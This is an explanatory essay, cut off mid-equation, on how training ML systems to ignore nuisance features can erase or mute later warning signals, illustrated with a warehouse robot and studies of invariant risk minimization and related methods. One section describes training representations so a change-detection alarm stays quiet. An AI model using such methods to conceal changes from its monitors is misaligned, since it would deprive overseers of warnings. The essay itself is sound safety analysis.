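# When a feature an AI system learned to ignore becomes a warning signal

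## How an ignored feature can become a warning

In machine learning, invariance means that a system's output, or the internal numbers behind it, stays the same when some feature of the input changes. A face-recognition system that is invariant to lighting gives a person the same name at noon and at dusk. Engineers want this property because most of what a camera or microphone picks up is irrelevant to the task. But they judge what is irrelevant under the conditions in which they collected their data. If those conditions change, a colour, sound or background that never mattered can start to accompany danger, and a system that is perfectly invariant to that feature will behave as it did before. Several research fields each cover part of this problem, but no established procedure covers all of it, from choosing what a system should ignore to checking that it still reacts to a warning nobody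 foresaw.

### A robot and a yellow patch

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a robot to carry boxes around a warehouse. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and later parts of the network use those numbers to pick a route and a speed. This list is the *representation*, and the later parts get information from the camera only through it.

The floors in the training data are bare concrete or painted green, and about 2% of scenes include a yellow patch of old tape or worn lane marking. Floor colour doesn't affect where the robot should go, so the engineers train the network to produce the same representation whatever the colour. Some months after deployment, the warehouse removes its old markings and starts storing a solvent that contains a yellow dye, and some of the drums leak. Yellow still appears in about 2% of scenes, but it now usually means a spill,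 which the robot should not drive through.

Floor colour was a *nuisance feature*, one that training treats as irrelevant to the task. Achille and Soatto (2017) define this formally in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, using the mutual information $I(a;b)$, the number of bits by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. If $y$ is the right answer to the task, $n$ the feature and $z$ the representation, then $n$ is a nuisance for the task if $I(y;n)=0$, and $z$ is invariant to $n$ if $I(z;n)=0$. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, apply their definition image by image, calling a feature irrelevant to a task if changing that feature alone never changes the correct label.

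Both definitions mention a task, which matters because a feature that is irrelevant to one task may be relevant to another. Floor colour was irrelevant to choosing a route, but nobody established that it was irrelevant to danger, because the labels did not cover danger.

Achille and Soatto also studied representations that keep everything the task needs, in cases where the input fully determines the right answer. They proved that such a representation is as insensitive as possible to nuisances if and only if it holds as little information about the input as possible. Making it as insensitive as possible therefore discards everything not needed to predict the labels, including features that nobody considered.

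### Why engineers want invariance anyway

Engineers have good reason to train a system to ignore some features, as *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows. A commercial image-tagging service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. The paper also tested a classifier trained on pictures from wildlife cameras, which stay in one place, so each camera always has the same background. The classifier got 19% of animals wrong at the locations it had trained on and 41% wrong at new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error to about 20% at new locations and 8% at the old ones. The error at new locations was still more than double, so background was probably not the only cause.

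*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the mechanism with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal. The link between pasture and cows is a *spurious correlation*. It holds in the training data, but there is no reason to expect it to hold in the same way elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues find such links by keeping the data in separate *environments*, meaning the different conditions under which people collected them, such as two countries or two hospitals. If 80% of cows stand on green pasture in one country and 90% in the other, the difference shows that the link is unstable. Shuffling all the pictures together, which is common practice, removes that evidence. The paper's training method, invariant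 risk minimization, looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment.

The warehouse engineers could easily have had the same problem. If one training site had painted the floor green in front of its loading bays, a robot trained there might have learned to head for green, and would then have gone to the wrong place at the next site. If every training site had used green paint this way, the engineers could not have found the problem from the data. Zhao (2026) points out this limit for spurious features in general in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

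Robot-control models have this weakness too. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested them in simulation on tasks such as picking up a named object. OpenVLA, an openly released model, succeeded in 76.5% of ordinary trials, 25.3% of trials with changed table and scene textures, and 4.4% of trials with changed lighting. Newer systems do much better. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao et al., 2026) ran six of them on the same benchmark and measured an average success rate of 95% under changed lighting, although results under changed backgrounds still ranged from 67% to 96%. The problem remains at one of the benchmark's harder settings, where the model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) succeeded in 53.5% of trials under extreme lighting and 55.6% on unfamiliar table textures.

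Models that answer questions about pictures also rely on backgrounds. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best of 15 models answered 37.1% of questions correctly on a test of real spurious correlations. The test was built from another model's mistakes, so a low score was partly to be expected. But extra training on examples of such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, which suggests that the correlations caused much of the difficulty. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) still lists links between objects and their usual backgrounds as an important reason why such models report objects that are not in the picture.

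It is reasonable to demand invariance, but a steady score can also be a sign that a model is ignoring something it should use. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions hurt their robot models less than most other changes did, which looked like a good grasp of language. But when they deleted the instructions altogether, one of the stronger models did about as well as before on a whole set of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry on with the original target. These models were in a sense invariant to the instructions that were supposed to direct them. Success rates under harmless rewording could not reveal this, so detecting it required a change that ought to alter the behaviour.

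### What the yellow patch is worth

Put numbers on the warehouse after the solvent arrives. Yellow appears in 2% of scenes. The probability of danger is 0.6 in a scene with yellow and 0.001 in a scene without it. In 10,000 scenes this comes to:

| Floor | Scenes | Dangerous scenes | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow patch | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| No yellow | 9,800 | about 10 | 0.1% |
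| All scenes | 10,000 | about 130 | 1.3% |

Suppose colour is the only thing in the image that is related to danger. A robot that cannot detect colour then cannot tell the table's two rows apart. Its best estimate of the probability of danger is the overall average in every scene, $0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.013$, or 1.3%. If it stops only when that probability exceeds 5%, it never stops, and it drives into all 130 dangerous scenes. A robot with the same rule and working colour vision stops 200 times, 120 of them in dangerous scenes, and misses about 10 dangerous scenes.

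The same loss can be measured in bits. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability $p$ is its entropy, $H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and close to zero for an event that almost never happens. With $p = 0.013$, it is about 0.10 bits. Given the floor colour, the average remaining uncertainty is $0.02 \times 0.971 + 0.98 \times 0.011 \approx 0.03$ bits, so knowing the colour removes about 0.07 of the 0.10 bits.

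Could a cleverer system downstream make up for the missing colour? A basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, rules it out. Let $D$ be the danger, $X$ the camera image, $Z$ the representation and $A$ anything computed from $Z$, such as an action or an alarm. If each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, they form a chain $D \to X \to Z \to A$, and

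$$I(D;A) \le I(D;Z) \le I(D;X).$$

No later computation on the representation can recover what the representation dropped. Here $I(D;X)$ is 0.07 bits. If $Z$ is fully invariant to colour, then $I(D;Z)$ is zero, and anything computed from $Z$ also contains no information about $D$. A bigger planning module, more computing time or an instruction to watch out for spills will not help.

The inequality depends on the chain. A gas sensor, a worker's radio call or a second camera feed that bypasses $Z$ gives the robot another way to learn about the spill. The robot can also learn about it from a side effect that survives in the representation, such as a glossy surface or an odd outline.

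The inequality also doesn't guarantee that the information a representation keeps is easy to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with an encrypted message, which in the classical sense contains all of the enemy's plans but is useless to a reader who lacks the computing power to break the code. The paper proposes a measure that counts only the information a given class of models can extract. By that measure, processing can create information, as decryption does. Later stages of a network can therefore make information in the representation easier to use, but they can't restore information the representation has lost.

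### Removed, unused or not acted on

Imagine the robot rolling straight across a yellow patch. From the outside this is one failure, but it has three possible causes.

The network may have *removed* the signal, so that the representation is the same with and without yellow. The engineers then have to retrain the part of the network that produces the representation, or add a sensor or data path that bypasses that part.

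The signal may be *unused*, meaning that the representation differs when the patch is yellow, but the difference affects nothing downstream. This problem is easier to fix. Adding a small classifier on top of the existing representation, trained on some labelled spills, may be enough.

Or the signal may be *not acted on*. The robot registers the yellow patch, perhaps even logs a probable spill, and drives on. Its perception works, so the fix belongs in the decision rule, the instructions or the training of the behaviour. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in software. In 97.5% of runs, an AI agent came across a command documented as returning the complete solution to its task, but it called the command in only 0.5% of runs.

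A repair based on a wrong diagnosis is wasted. If the robot's estimate is 1.3% in every scene, lowering its stopping threshold from 5% to 2% changes nothing, and lowering it to 1% makes the robot stop everywhere.

Ordinary training can weaken a feature the task does not need without erasing it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks to sort pictures by shape, texture or colour while the other two features varied at random. They then fitted a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given feature from the network's representation. The probe predicted the unneeded features less accurately than it did from an untrained network, but still better than chance. Training explicitly for invariance to a feature may well erase more of it.

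*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard language model, two different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states, both before and after training. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same state, and the paper gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the internal states. A text model that overlooks a warning in its prompt has therefore most likely kept the information but not used it or not acted on it. However, the proof covers text and not camera images, and deliberately rounding the model's numbers can break it. Two states can also differ too slightly for the difference to be useful, so information may be present but unusable, as with the encrypted message. Similarly, a probe that fails to find colour in the robot's representation doesn't quite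 prove that colour is gone, because the probe may be too weak.

### A new meaning or a new sight

The yellow patch is a familiar feature with a new meaning. The robot could also encounter something that no training image contained, such as violet foam from a burst fire extinguisher. An image of the foam is an *out-of-distribution (OOD) input*, meaning it comes from a different source than the training data. The two cases are easy to confuse, but a safeguard against one may not work against the other.

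Research on monitoring deployed models distinguishes two kinds of change by factoring the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ as $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. The first factor is how often each input occurs, and the second is how likely each answer is to be correct for that input. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), researchers usually call a change in the first factor virtual drift and a change in the second real drift. Zhao calls a change in the first factor with the second held fixed "covariate shift", and a change in the second "concept shift". Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) note in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that a monitor without access to the correct answers can detect a change only if the inputs change.

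In the warehouse, yellow made up 2% of scenes both before and after the solvent came. If the spills look just like the old tape, the images are statistically unchanged, and no monitor that examines images alone will detect a difference, even one with perfect colour vision. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a skidding robot, a gas reading or a worker who reports the leak. Better training couldn't have taught the robot the new meaning of yellow in advance, because yellow didn't have that meaning yet. But training could have kept the colour in the robot's representation, so that the robot could connect the first few reports to it.

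Real spills would probably not match old tape so closely. A wet edge or a new location would slightly change the inputs along with their meaning, so a monitor might detect the difference.

The violet foam is different because the images do change. An OOD detector, which scores how unfamiliar an input is, could in principle flag the foam the first time it appears, without any reports. But if the detector uses the colour-blind representation as its input, it too may fail to distinguish violet foam on the floor from plain concrete. If it does work, it will also flag harmless new objects, such as an orange doormat.

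## Choosing what a system is trained to ignore

The warehouse engineers wanted a robot that picks the same route whatever the floor colour. They could train it with data augmentation, where a person chooses which features to discard, or with one of the other methods in this section. In those methods, the training process infers what to discard from differences within the data, so it may discard features that nobody has examined.

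### Changing the input and keeping the label

Data augmentation means altering training inputs while keeping their labels. The engineers take an image labelled "turn left", shift its colours at random, and train on the altered copy with the same label. A network that relies on floor colour then makes mistakes during training, which pushes it towards other features. The technique is standard. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained most of their image classifiers with random crops, mirror flips and colour changes, and turned each image grey with 10% probability (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020).

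Augmentation relies on the alteration never changing the right answer. Mirroring an image is harmless if the task is to recognize cows, but it turns a left turn into a right turn. Engineers can usually check whether an alteration changes the labels they have, but they can't check this for danger, which has no label. When they recolour a yellow patch of floor green and keep the label, they treat the two floors as equivalent in every respect that matters.

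Augmentation of this kind constrains only the network's final answer, so its internal representation may still contain some colour information. Other methods, such as contrastive learning with colour changes, also train the network to represent the altered copies similarly.

### Hiding where the data came from

In adversarial removal, the engineers collect data at several sites, which serve as the environments. One network produces the representation, and a second network, the adversary, learns to predict from it which site each image came from. The engineers train the first network to solve the task while making the adversary fail. If this works, representations from all sites have the same distribution.

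The method treats whatever distinguishes the sites as irrelevant. If one site has many forklifts and another has almost none, forklifts help identify the site, so training pushes the network to discard information about them. Only the labels counteract this. If the demonstrated routes go around forklifts, the network has to keep that information to predict the routes. The labels don't require it to keep information about a puddle that never affected them.

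Arjovsky and colleagues criticize the approach on similar grounds. The features that determine the label can be more common in one environment than in another, in which case forcing their distributions to match imposes the wrong invariance.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) allows features to be more common in some environments than in others. What has to stay the same is the best way of getting from the representation to the label. Let $\Phi$ be the part of the network that produces the representation, $w$ the classifier on top of it, and $R^e$ the average error in environment $e$. The objective is

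$$\min_{\Phi,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

Minimizing the sum keeps errors low. The constraint requires that replacing $w$ with a classifier made for any single environment would not improve performance in that environment.

This is hard to solve, because testing one candidate representation means finding the best classifier for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

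$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction as a score, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures how quickly the error in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved slightly away from 1. If the gradient is zero in every environment, scaling the scores slightly up or down wouldn't reduce the error in any of them. $\lambda$ sets how much weight the gradient gets relative to accuracy.

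### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, a dataset they made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25, so even a classifier that recognises every digit can predict the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swapped the colours with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour, with red meaning 1 and green meaning 0, is therefore right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test.

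| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) learned to rely on colour and did much worse than guessing once the link between colour and label reversed. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) was 17 points less accurate than ERM in training but 50 points more accurate in the test. Removing the colour from the images worked better than IRM, so IRM is mainly useful when engineers don't know which feature is the problem.

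A simplified version of the task shows how the penalty finds it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to two numbers, one for the digit group and one for the colour. Each number is +1 or −1, as is the label $y$. The error is half the squared difference between the output and $y$.

For a network that outputs 0.7 times the colour, the gradient in the penalty is $0.7^2 - 0.7\,\mathbb{E}[\text{colour}\times y]$. The average of colour times $y$ is $0.8-0.2=0.6$ in the first environment and $0.9-0.1=0.8$ in the second, so the gradients are $+0.07$ and $-0.07$. A smaller multiplier would reduce the error in the first environment, and a larger one would reduce it in the second. For a network that outputs 0.5 times the digit group, the average of digit group times $y$ is 0.5 in both environments, so both gradients are $0.25-0.25=0$.

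The colour rule has the lower total error, 0.51 against 0.75, but it also has a penalty of about $0.01\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 25, the digit rule has the lower sum of error and penalty. A ten-point difference between two environments is enough to make colour count as a nuisance.

### A guarantee about one label

For common measures of error, the IRM constraint is equivalent to requiring that inputs with the same representation have the same average label $y$ in every environment. This requirement involves no other variable. Suppose that after deployment, red digits of any shape start to accompany some danger $D$. A perfect IRM representation contains only the digit's shape, so it holds no information about $D$. Accuracy on $y$ would stay at 75%, so the engineers' usual test would show nothing wrong.

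IRM targets features whose link to the label varies, such as green paint that marks loading bays more often at some sites than at others. Features that are irrelevant to the label, such as yellow tape that never had anything to do with the route, can stay in the representation or disappear from it without violating the constraint. But if the easiest way to remove the green is to remove all colour, the representation loses the yellow as well.

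Under the theory, very large changes also count as harmless. In one of Arjovsky and colleagues' examples, an input $x_1$ determines $y$, and a second input $x_2$ is a consequence of $y$. The predictor should keep working even in an environment that fixes $x_2$ at a million. The ideal predictor uses only $x_1$, so this doesn't change its answers. That is correct for predicting $y$, but in a real machine, a sensor that suddenly reads one million would usually warrant an alarm.

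### Training a robot to keep an alarm quiet

IRM needs someone to divide the data into environments. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, proposes a method that needs only the order in which the data were collected. It trains a network to produce representations in which a change detector finds no change. The data then look to the detector as if they came from one unchanging source, which is why Majumdar calls the method deceptive.

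The detector is a conformal martingale. For each new data point, it measures the distance to the nearest other point so far and ranks it against the same distance for each earlier point. If the source never changes, the ranks spread evenly. After a change, new points tend to lie unusually far from the others, and the ranks bunch together. The detector keeps a running total, like the capital of a gambler betting against an even spread, which stays small while nothing changes and can grow quickly after a change. If the alarm goes off when this total exceeds $1/\alpha$, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, so a threshold of 100 means at most 1%.

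Majumdar adds a smoothed version of this capital, $\tilde S_t$, to the ordinary training error. With $\phi$ for the representation, $f$ for the part that turns it into an answer, and $T$ examples in order of collection, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(y_t, f(\phi(x_t))\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde S_t\big(\phi(x_1),\dots,\phi(x_t)\big).$$

The first term is the error on the task. The second grows when the detector finds evidence of a change, so training favours representations that hide the change.

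The main experiment trains a simulated robot to pick up a red block and place it in a bowl. The robot learns from 300 expert demonstrations in three groups of 100, each with a different combination of table and bowl colours. The test uses a fourth combination. Colours are given as red, green and blue components from 0 to 1.

| Demonstrations | Table | Bowl |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0, 0.2, 0.7 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
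| Second 100 | 0, 0.4, 0.9 | 0, 0.2, 0.7 |
| Third 100 | 0, 0.3, 0.6 | 0, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Test | 0, 0.9, 0.4 | 0, 0.7, 0.2 |

Majumdar used the method only for the network that chooses where to place the block, because the network that finds the red block worked with the new colours without it. With ordinary training, the robot was almost perfect on the training colours but much worse on the test colours. With deceptive training, it kept working on the test colours.

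Majumdar then ran the detector on the training sequence in three forms. On the raw images, the capital spiked soon after the first change of table colour. It also spiked on the representations from ordinary training, so those representations still contained the colour. It stayed low throughout on the representations from deceptive training.

The paper presents the quiet alarm as a success, and for placing blocks it is one. Majumdar didn't test any change that signalled danger, so treating the quiet alarm as a hazard is an inference, though a fairly small one. The detector could pick up the colour change from the raw images, but lost that ability when it used the trained representations. If a similar colour change later meant a chemical spill, an alarm that relied on these representations would probably stay quiet too. The spike on the raw images shows that the robot still received the information,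 so an alarm placed earlier in the system could have used it.

Majumdar also points out that the red component is always zero, as the table shows, so training gave the network a reason to ignore changes in blue and green but not in red. A representation that still reacts to red would not trigger the detector during training, and could fail on a reddish table. That is a weakness for placing blocks, but it could happen to help with noticing warnings. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so a robot with this training might still register a yellow spill, though an engineer couldn't count on it.

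Another limit is that a better detector may find changes in the representation that this one misses. The method is also sensitive to its settings. When Majumdar varied them on a small two-dimensional problem, average test accuracy ranged from 51% to 72%. The best possible accuracy on that problem without the unreliable feature is 75%.

Using time to decide what is irrelevant risks discarding genuinely new patterns. For this reason, Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, advises against using time periods as environments when training models that keep learning after deployment. Deceptive risk minimization has no explicit periods, but it does train the system to hide change over time. If a new kind of spill had appeared halfway through the recordings, training would have favored hiding it too, unless the demonstrations already showed a response to it.

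### How much invariance training delivers

These hazards matter only if training produces the intended invariance. For several years, research on IRM suggested that it often doesn't.

Kamath and colleagues found a case in which the practical version of IRM relies on colour more than ordinary training (ERM) does. In their two-number version of Colored MNIST, the digit group matched the label 90% of the time, and the colour matched it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. Switching the colour while keeping the digit group the same changed the output of the ideal IRM solution by 0, that of ERM by 0.49, and that of the practical version by 0.66. When the link between colour and label was reversed, their errors were 0.18, 0.28 and 0.38, in the same order. Adding more environments of the same kind didn't help. The practical version checks only whether scaling the scores up or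 down would reduce the error, and some predictors that use colour pass that check in every environment.

That result assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on the same problem, IRM and ERM did about equally well. IRM clearly beat ERM on the original Colored MNIST, but Kamath and colleagues noted that the original experiment had chosen IRM's settings partly by how well they did on the test environment, which an engineer can't do for conditions that haven't occurred yet.

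Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a model where the input is a linear mixture of stable and unstable features, IRM recovers the right solution only if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. A company with five warehouses as its environments could handle at most four such dimensions, and images normally have far more.

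Their result for nonlinear models is more worrying. They proved that some predictors almost satisfy the IRM objective and are nearly indistinguishable from the ideal one on the training data, yet behave like ERM predictors on data far enough from it. An engineer who checked such a robot in familiar conditions would conclude that it ignores colour. In an unfamiliar building, it might start responding to colour again, possibly in the wrong way.

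Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods, including IRM, adversarial removal and ERM, on seven image collections, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that ERM, with a modern network and data augmentation, performed as well as the best published methods. On Office-Home, a standard benchmark, their version of ERM averaged 67.5% on unseen environments, against 65.5% for the best earlier result. In the 2026 essay, Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, still describes the evidence for IRM over ERM as limited and adds that there is no general recipe for choosing environments.

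If IRM fails to remove a colour, the colour can still serve as a warning, but engineers can't rely on this because they don't know which features survived. Invariance training can also remove too much, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call over-invariance in *DivIL*. An over-invariant model uses only part of the stable information, and that part is enough in training but not elsewhere.

They tested for it with artificial data containing eight stable and eight unstable features. They trained networks with IRMv1 and a related method, VREx, and measured how strongly the representation responded to each group of stable features on its own. Some groups had much less effect than others. This is only suggestive, because the features differed in variability by design and a weak response doesn't necessarily mean a feature was lost. They saw a similar pattern in graph data, where models usually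 focused on one stable structure when several could each predict the label. The robot's engineers would see no drop in training performance from this, because a second cue adds nothing while the first one works.

### Better results for text in 2026

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, report clearer benefits from IRM. They planted misleading cues in three collections of text, using three mechanisms. One mechanism was to insert a marker word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of collection and mechanism, by 7 to 58 percentage points, but it was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ERM on data like the training data.

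They also used real biographies, in which gender is linked to profession. They selected training data in which the link held 99% and 80% of the time, and reversed it in the test data. Average accuracy across ten pairs of professions was 43% with ERM and 79% with IRM.

These experiments favoured IRM because the researchers built the environments to expose the cue they wanted to remove. When they made the environments identical, IRM behaved like ERM, because it relies on differences between environments. Engineers who don't already suspect a particular feature may not collect data that would expose it.

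In these experiments, IRM left the cues unused but did not remove them. Grunenwald and colleagues used a fixed, pretrained language model to turn each text into 768 numbers and trained only a simple classifier on top, so ERM and IRM worked from the same representation. ERM relied heavily on the cues, which shows that they were readable there and that a second classifier could still detect them. In Majumdar's experiment, by contrast, training changed the representation.

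### Teaching language models to disregard a cue

Consistency training applies the idea behind data augmentation to language models. Engineers write each prompt in two versions, with and without a cue that shouldn't affect the answer, and train the model to answer both the same way. The cue might be the user's guess at the answer, which the model shouldn't simply repeat.

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant to review software changes the same way no matter who submitted them, so that senior staff get no special treatment. Later, an attacker takes over one employee's account. That employee's name on a change is now a warning sign, but the assistant has learned to disregard it. The name is probably still in the assistant's internal states, as the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests, but the assistant doesn't act on it.

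An experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues suggests how much accuracy a system can lose when it is trained to ignore a feature, although it used IRM on a small text classifier, not consistency training. They inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. The ERM classifier was right 87% of the time when the name matched the review and 57% when it didn't. IRM with a strong penalty scored 73% and 67%. On reviews without an inserted name, it scored 72%, compared with 76% for ERM. IRM's smaller gap between matched and mismatched reviews may also be partly misleading, because the effects on positive and negative reviews partly cancelled out. With a weaker penalty, IRM was slightly more accurate than ERM overall but still quite sensitive to the names.

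Lopez-Paz sketches another approach but doesn't test it. A model answers the same question in several contexts, for example as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. It then extracts what the answers have in common, and engineers can also train it to give that common answer directly. This should remove details that depend only on how someone framed the question. But it could also remove a warning that only one specialist would recognize, such as the haematologist's mention of a possible leukaemia. A safer version would keep disagreements between the answers and show them to a person, at least where missing a danger would do much more harm than checking a false lead.

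### Before calling a feature a nuisance

The following questions for deciding what to ignore are inferred from how the methods work and where they failed. None of the experiments above tested such a checklist.

- Which label is the feature irrelevant to? The engineers should write it down, along with the outcomes that their labels don't cover, such as injury, fire or damage to the goods.

- Does the feature belong to the camera or to the world? A yellowish tint over the whole image usually comes from the lamps or the camera settings, whereas a yellow patch on a grey floor is a fact about the floor. Shifting all the colours in an image together teaches a network to tolerate the tint, and the patch still stands out from its surroundings. Recolouring floors one by one teaches it to ignore the patch. Where the narrower change solves the problem, it gives up less.

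- Do people already use the feature as a warning? Workers in a warehouse may rely on yellow tape, red lights or an unusual noise without anyone having labelled them. Asking the workers is cheap, though it won't reveal warnings that don't exist yet.

- How far did the feature vary in training, and in which directions? Majumdar's robot saw tables and bowls in several mixtures of blue and green, and none with any red. Its behaviour on red is unknown, and the engineers should record it as unknown instead of assuming that the robot ignores all colours.

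- Why do the environments differ? Two sites may have different paint because their managers had different tastes, or because one of them stores chemicals. In the second case, the difference contains safety information that a method such as adversarial removal would try to hide. Differences between earlier and later data need particular care, since a new danger also shows up as a change over time.

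- Is the invariance worth having? Plain training with modest augmentation is the natural comparison, and in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests it was hard to beat. If a stricter method adds only a point or two of accuracy in new conditions, the engineers may prefer to keep the feature.

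## Measuring what a trained model can no longer tell apart

After training the robot, the engineers need to know which differences between floors it can still detect. They have to examine the network directly, because no route in the data depended on floor colour, so the robot's delivery record doesn't show whether it can still tell colours apart.

### Three audits

One audit searches for different inputs with the same representation. Researchers call such inputs metamers, after the term for physically different lights that look identical to people. The engineers take an image of a yellow patch and adjust its pixels step by step until its representation matches that of a plain grey floor. If the adjusted image still clearly shows yellow, the network has removed the colour, at least for this pair of images. A search that finds no match proves little, because a better search might have found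 one.

Another audit trains a probe to predict floor colour from the representation. If the probe succeeds but the robot treats yellow and grey floors alike, the robot either doesn't use the colour information or doesn't act on it. The probe's success doesn't show that the robot uses the colour, because the probe learned to use it through its own training. The colour information may still be present even if the probe fails.

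The engineers can also change one feature at a time and watch the output. If they recolour a patch and the robot drives as before, recording the intermediate steps helps to show which kind of miss occurred. Identifying the kind in the last row below requires a test of the whole robot.

| Finding | Kind of miss |
|---|---|
| A yellow and a grey floor have the same representation | Removed |
| The representation changes with the colour, but the danger estimate doesn't | Unused |
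| The danger estimate rises on yellow, but the robot drives on | Not acted on |

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) explain the logic behind the table in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*. If the representation is invariant to a change, the output must be too, but the output can be invariant when the representation is not. They measure invariance in the representation by transforming an image in several ways, computing how far the results lie from their average, and dividing by the typical distance between different images. A low score can arise without learned invariance, because networks with random weights can score as more invariant than trained ones, and a network may be insensitive to everything on images very unlike its training data.

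Chen and colleagues automated the one-feature-at-a-time audit with an image generator that has 9,088 adjustable channels, many of which control a recognizable attribute such as glasses or lighting. The channels don't separate attributes perfectly, so adding glasses may also slightly alter the eyebrows. The tool ranks the channels by their effect on the model's output, then changes the most influential ones individually. It skips channels with little effect because the researchers were looking for irrelevant features that sway a model. An engineer looking for missed warnings would need to examine the skipped channels.

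### New content, same 1,000 outputs

The founding study of this problem is by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. An adversarial example is usually an image with a tiny change that a person would dismiss but that alters the model's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues defined the opposite failure. Let $G$ be the model up to some layer, or its final answer, and let $o$ be an oracle that gives the right label, such as a person. An image $x^*$ is an *invariance-based adversarial example* for $x$ if

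$$G(x^*) = G(x) \quad\text{but}\quad o(x^*) \neq o(x).$$

To find such images, they built an invertible network $F$, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers from which it can recompute the exact image. The classifier uses only the start of the list, $z_s$, which contains one score per class. They call $z_s$ the semantic variables and the rest, $z_n$, the nuisance variables. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network got 29.5% of images wrong, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, two widely used networks.

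The researchers then took $z_s$ from one photograph and $z_n$ from another, and ran the network backwards:

$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n).$$

The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but all 1,000 outputs exactly matched those of the first. They could combine almost any image content with any set of outputs this way. ResNet-152, a conventional network, had the same weakness. It can't run backwards, so they adjusted the pixels over 3,000 steps until the outputs approximately matched.

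In the table's terms, these images show an unused signal. An invertible network discards no information, so $z_n$ still contains everything about the second photograph. With handwritten digits, a separate classifier given only $z_n$ got 0.34% wrong, slightly fewer than the main classifier's 0.39%. But an alarm that receives only the class scores doesn't get this information.

### The independence loss and its theorem

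Jacobsen and colleagues trace the failure to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, not all of it. The information that the image contains about the label $y$ can be split in two ways:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n).$$

Ordinary training increases $I(y;z_s)$, but one reliable cue can be enough to achieve this, as with over-invariant models. The other evidence can then stay in $z_n$, which the classifier doesn't use.

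Their remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, adds a second classifier $D$ that tries to predict the label from $z_n$. The network trains to make it fail:

$$\min_{F}\max_{D}\; \Big[-\sum_i y_i \log \tilde F(x)_i + \sum_i y_i \log D(z_n)_i\Big].$$

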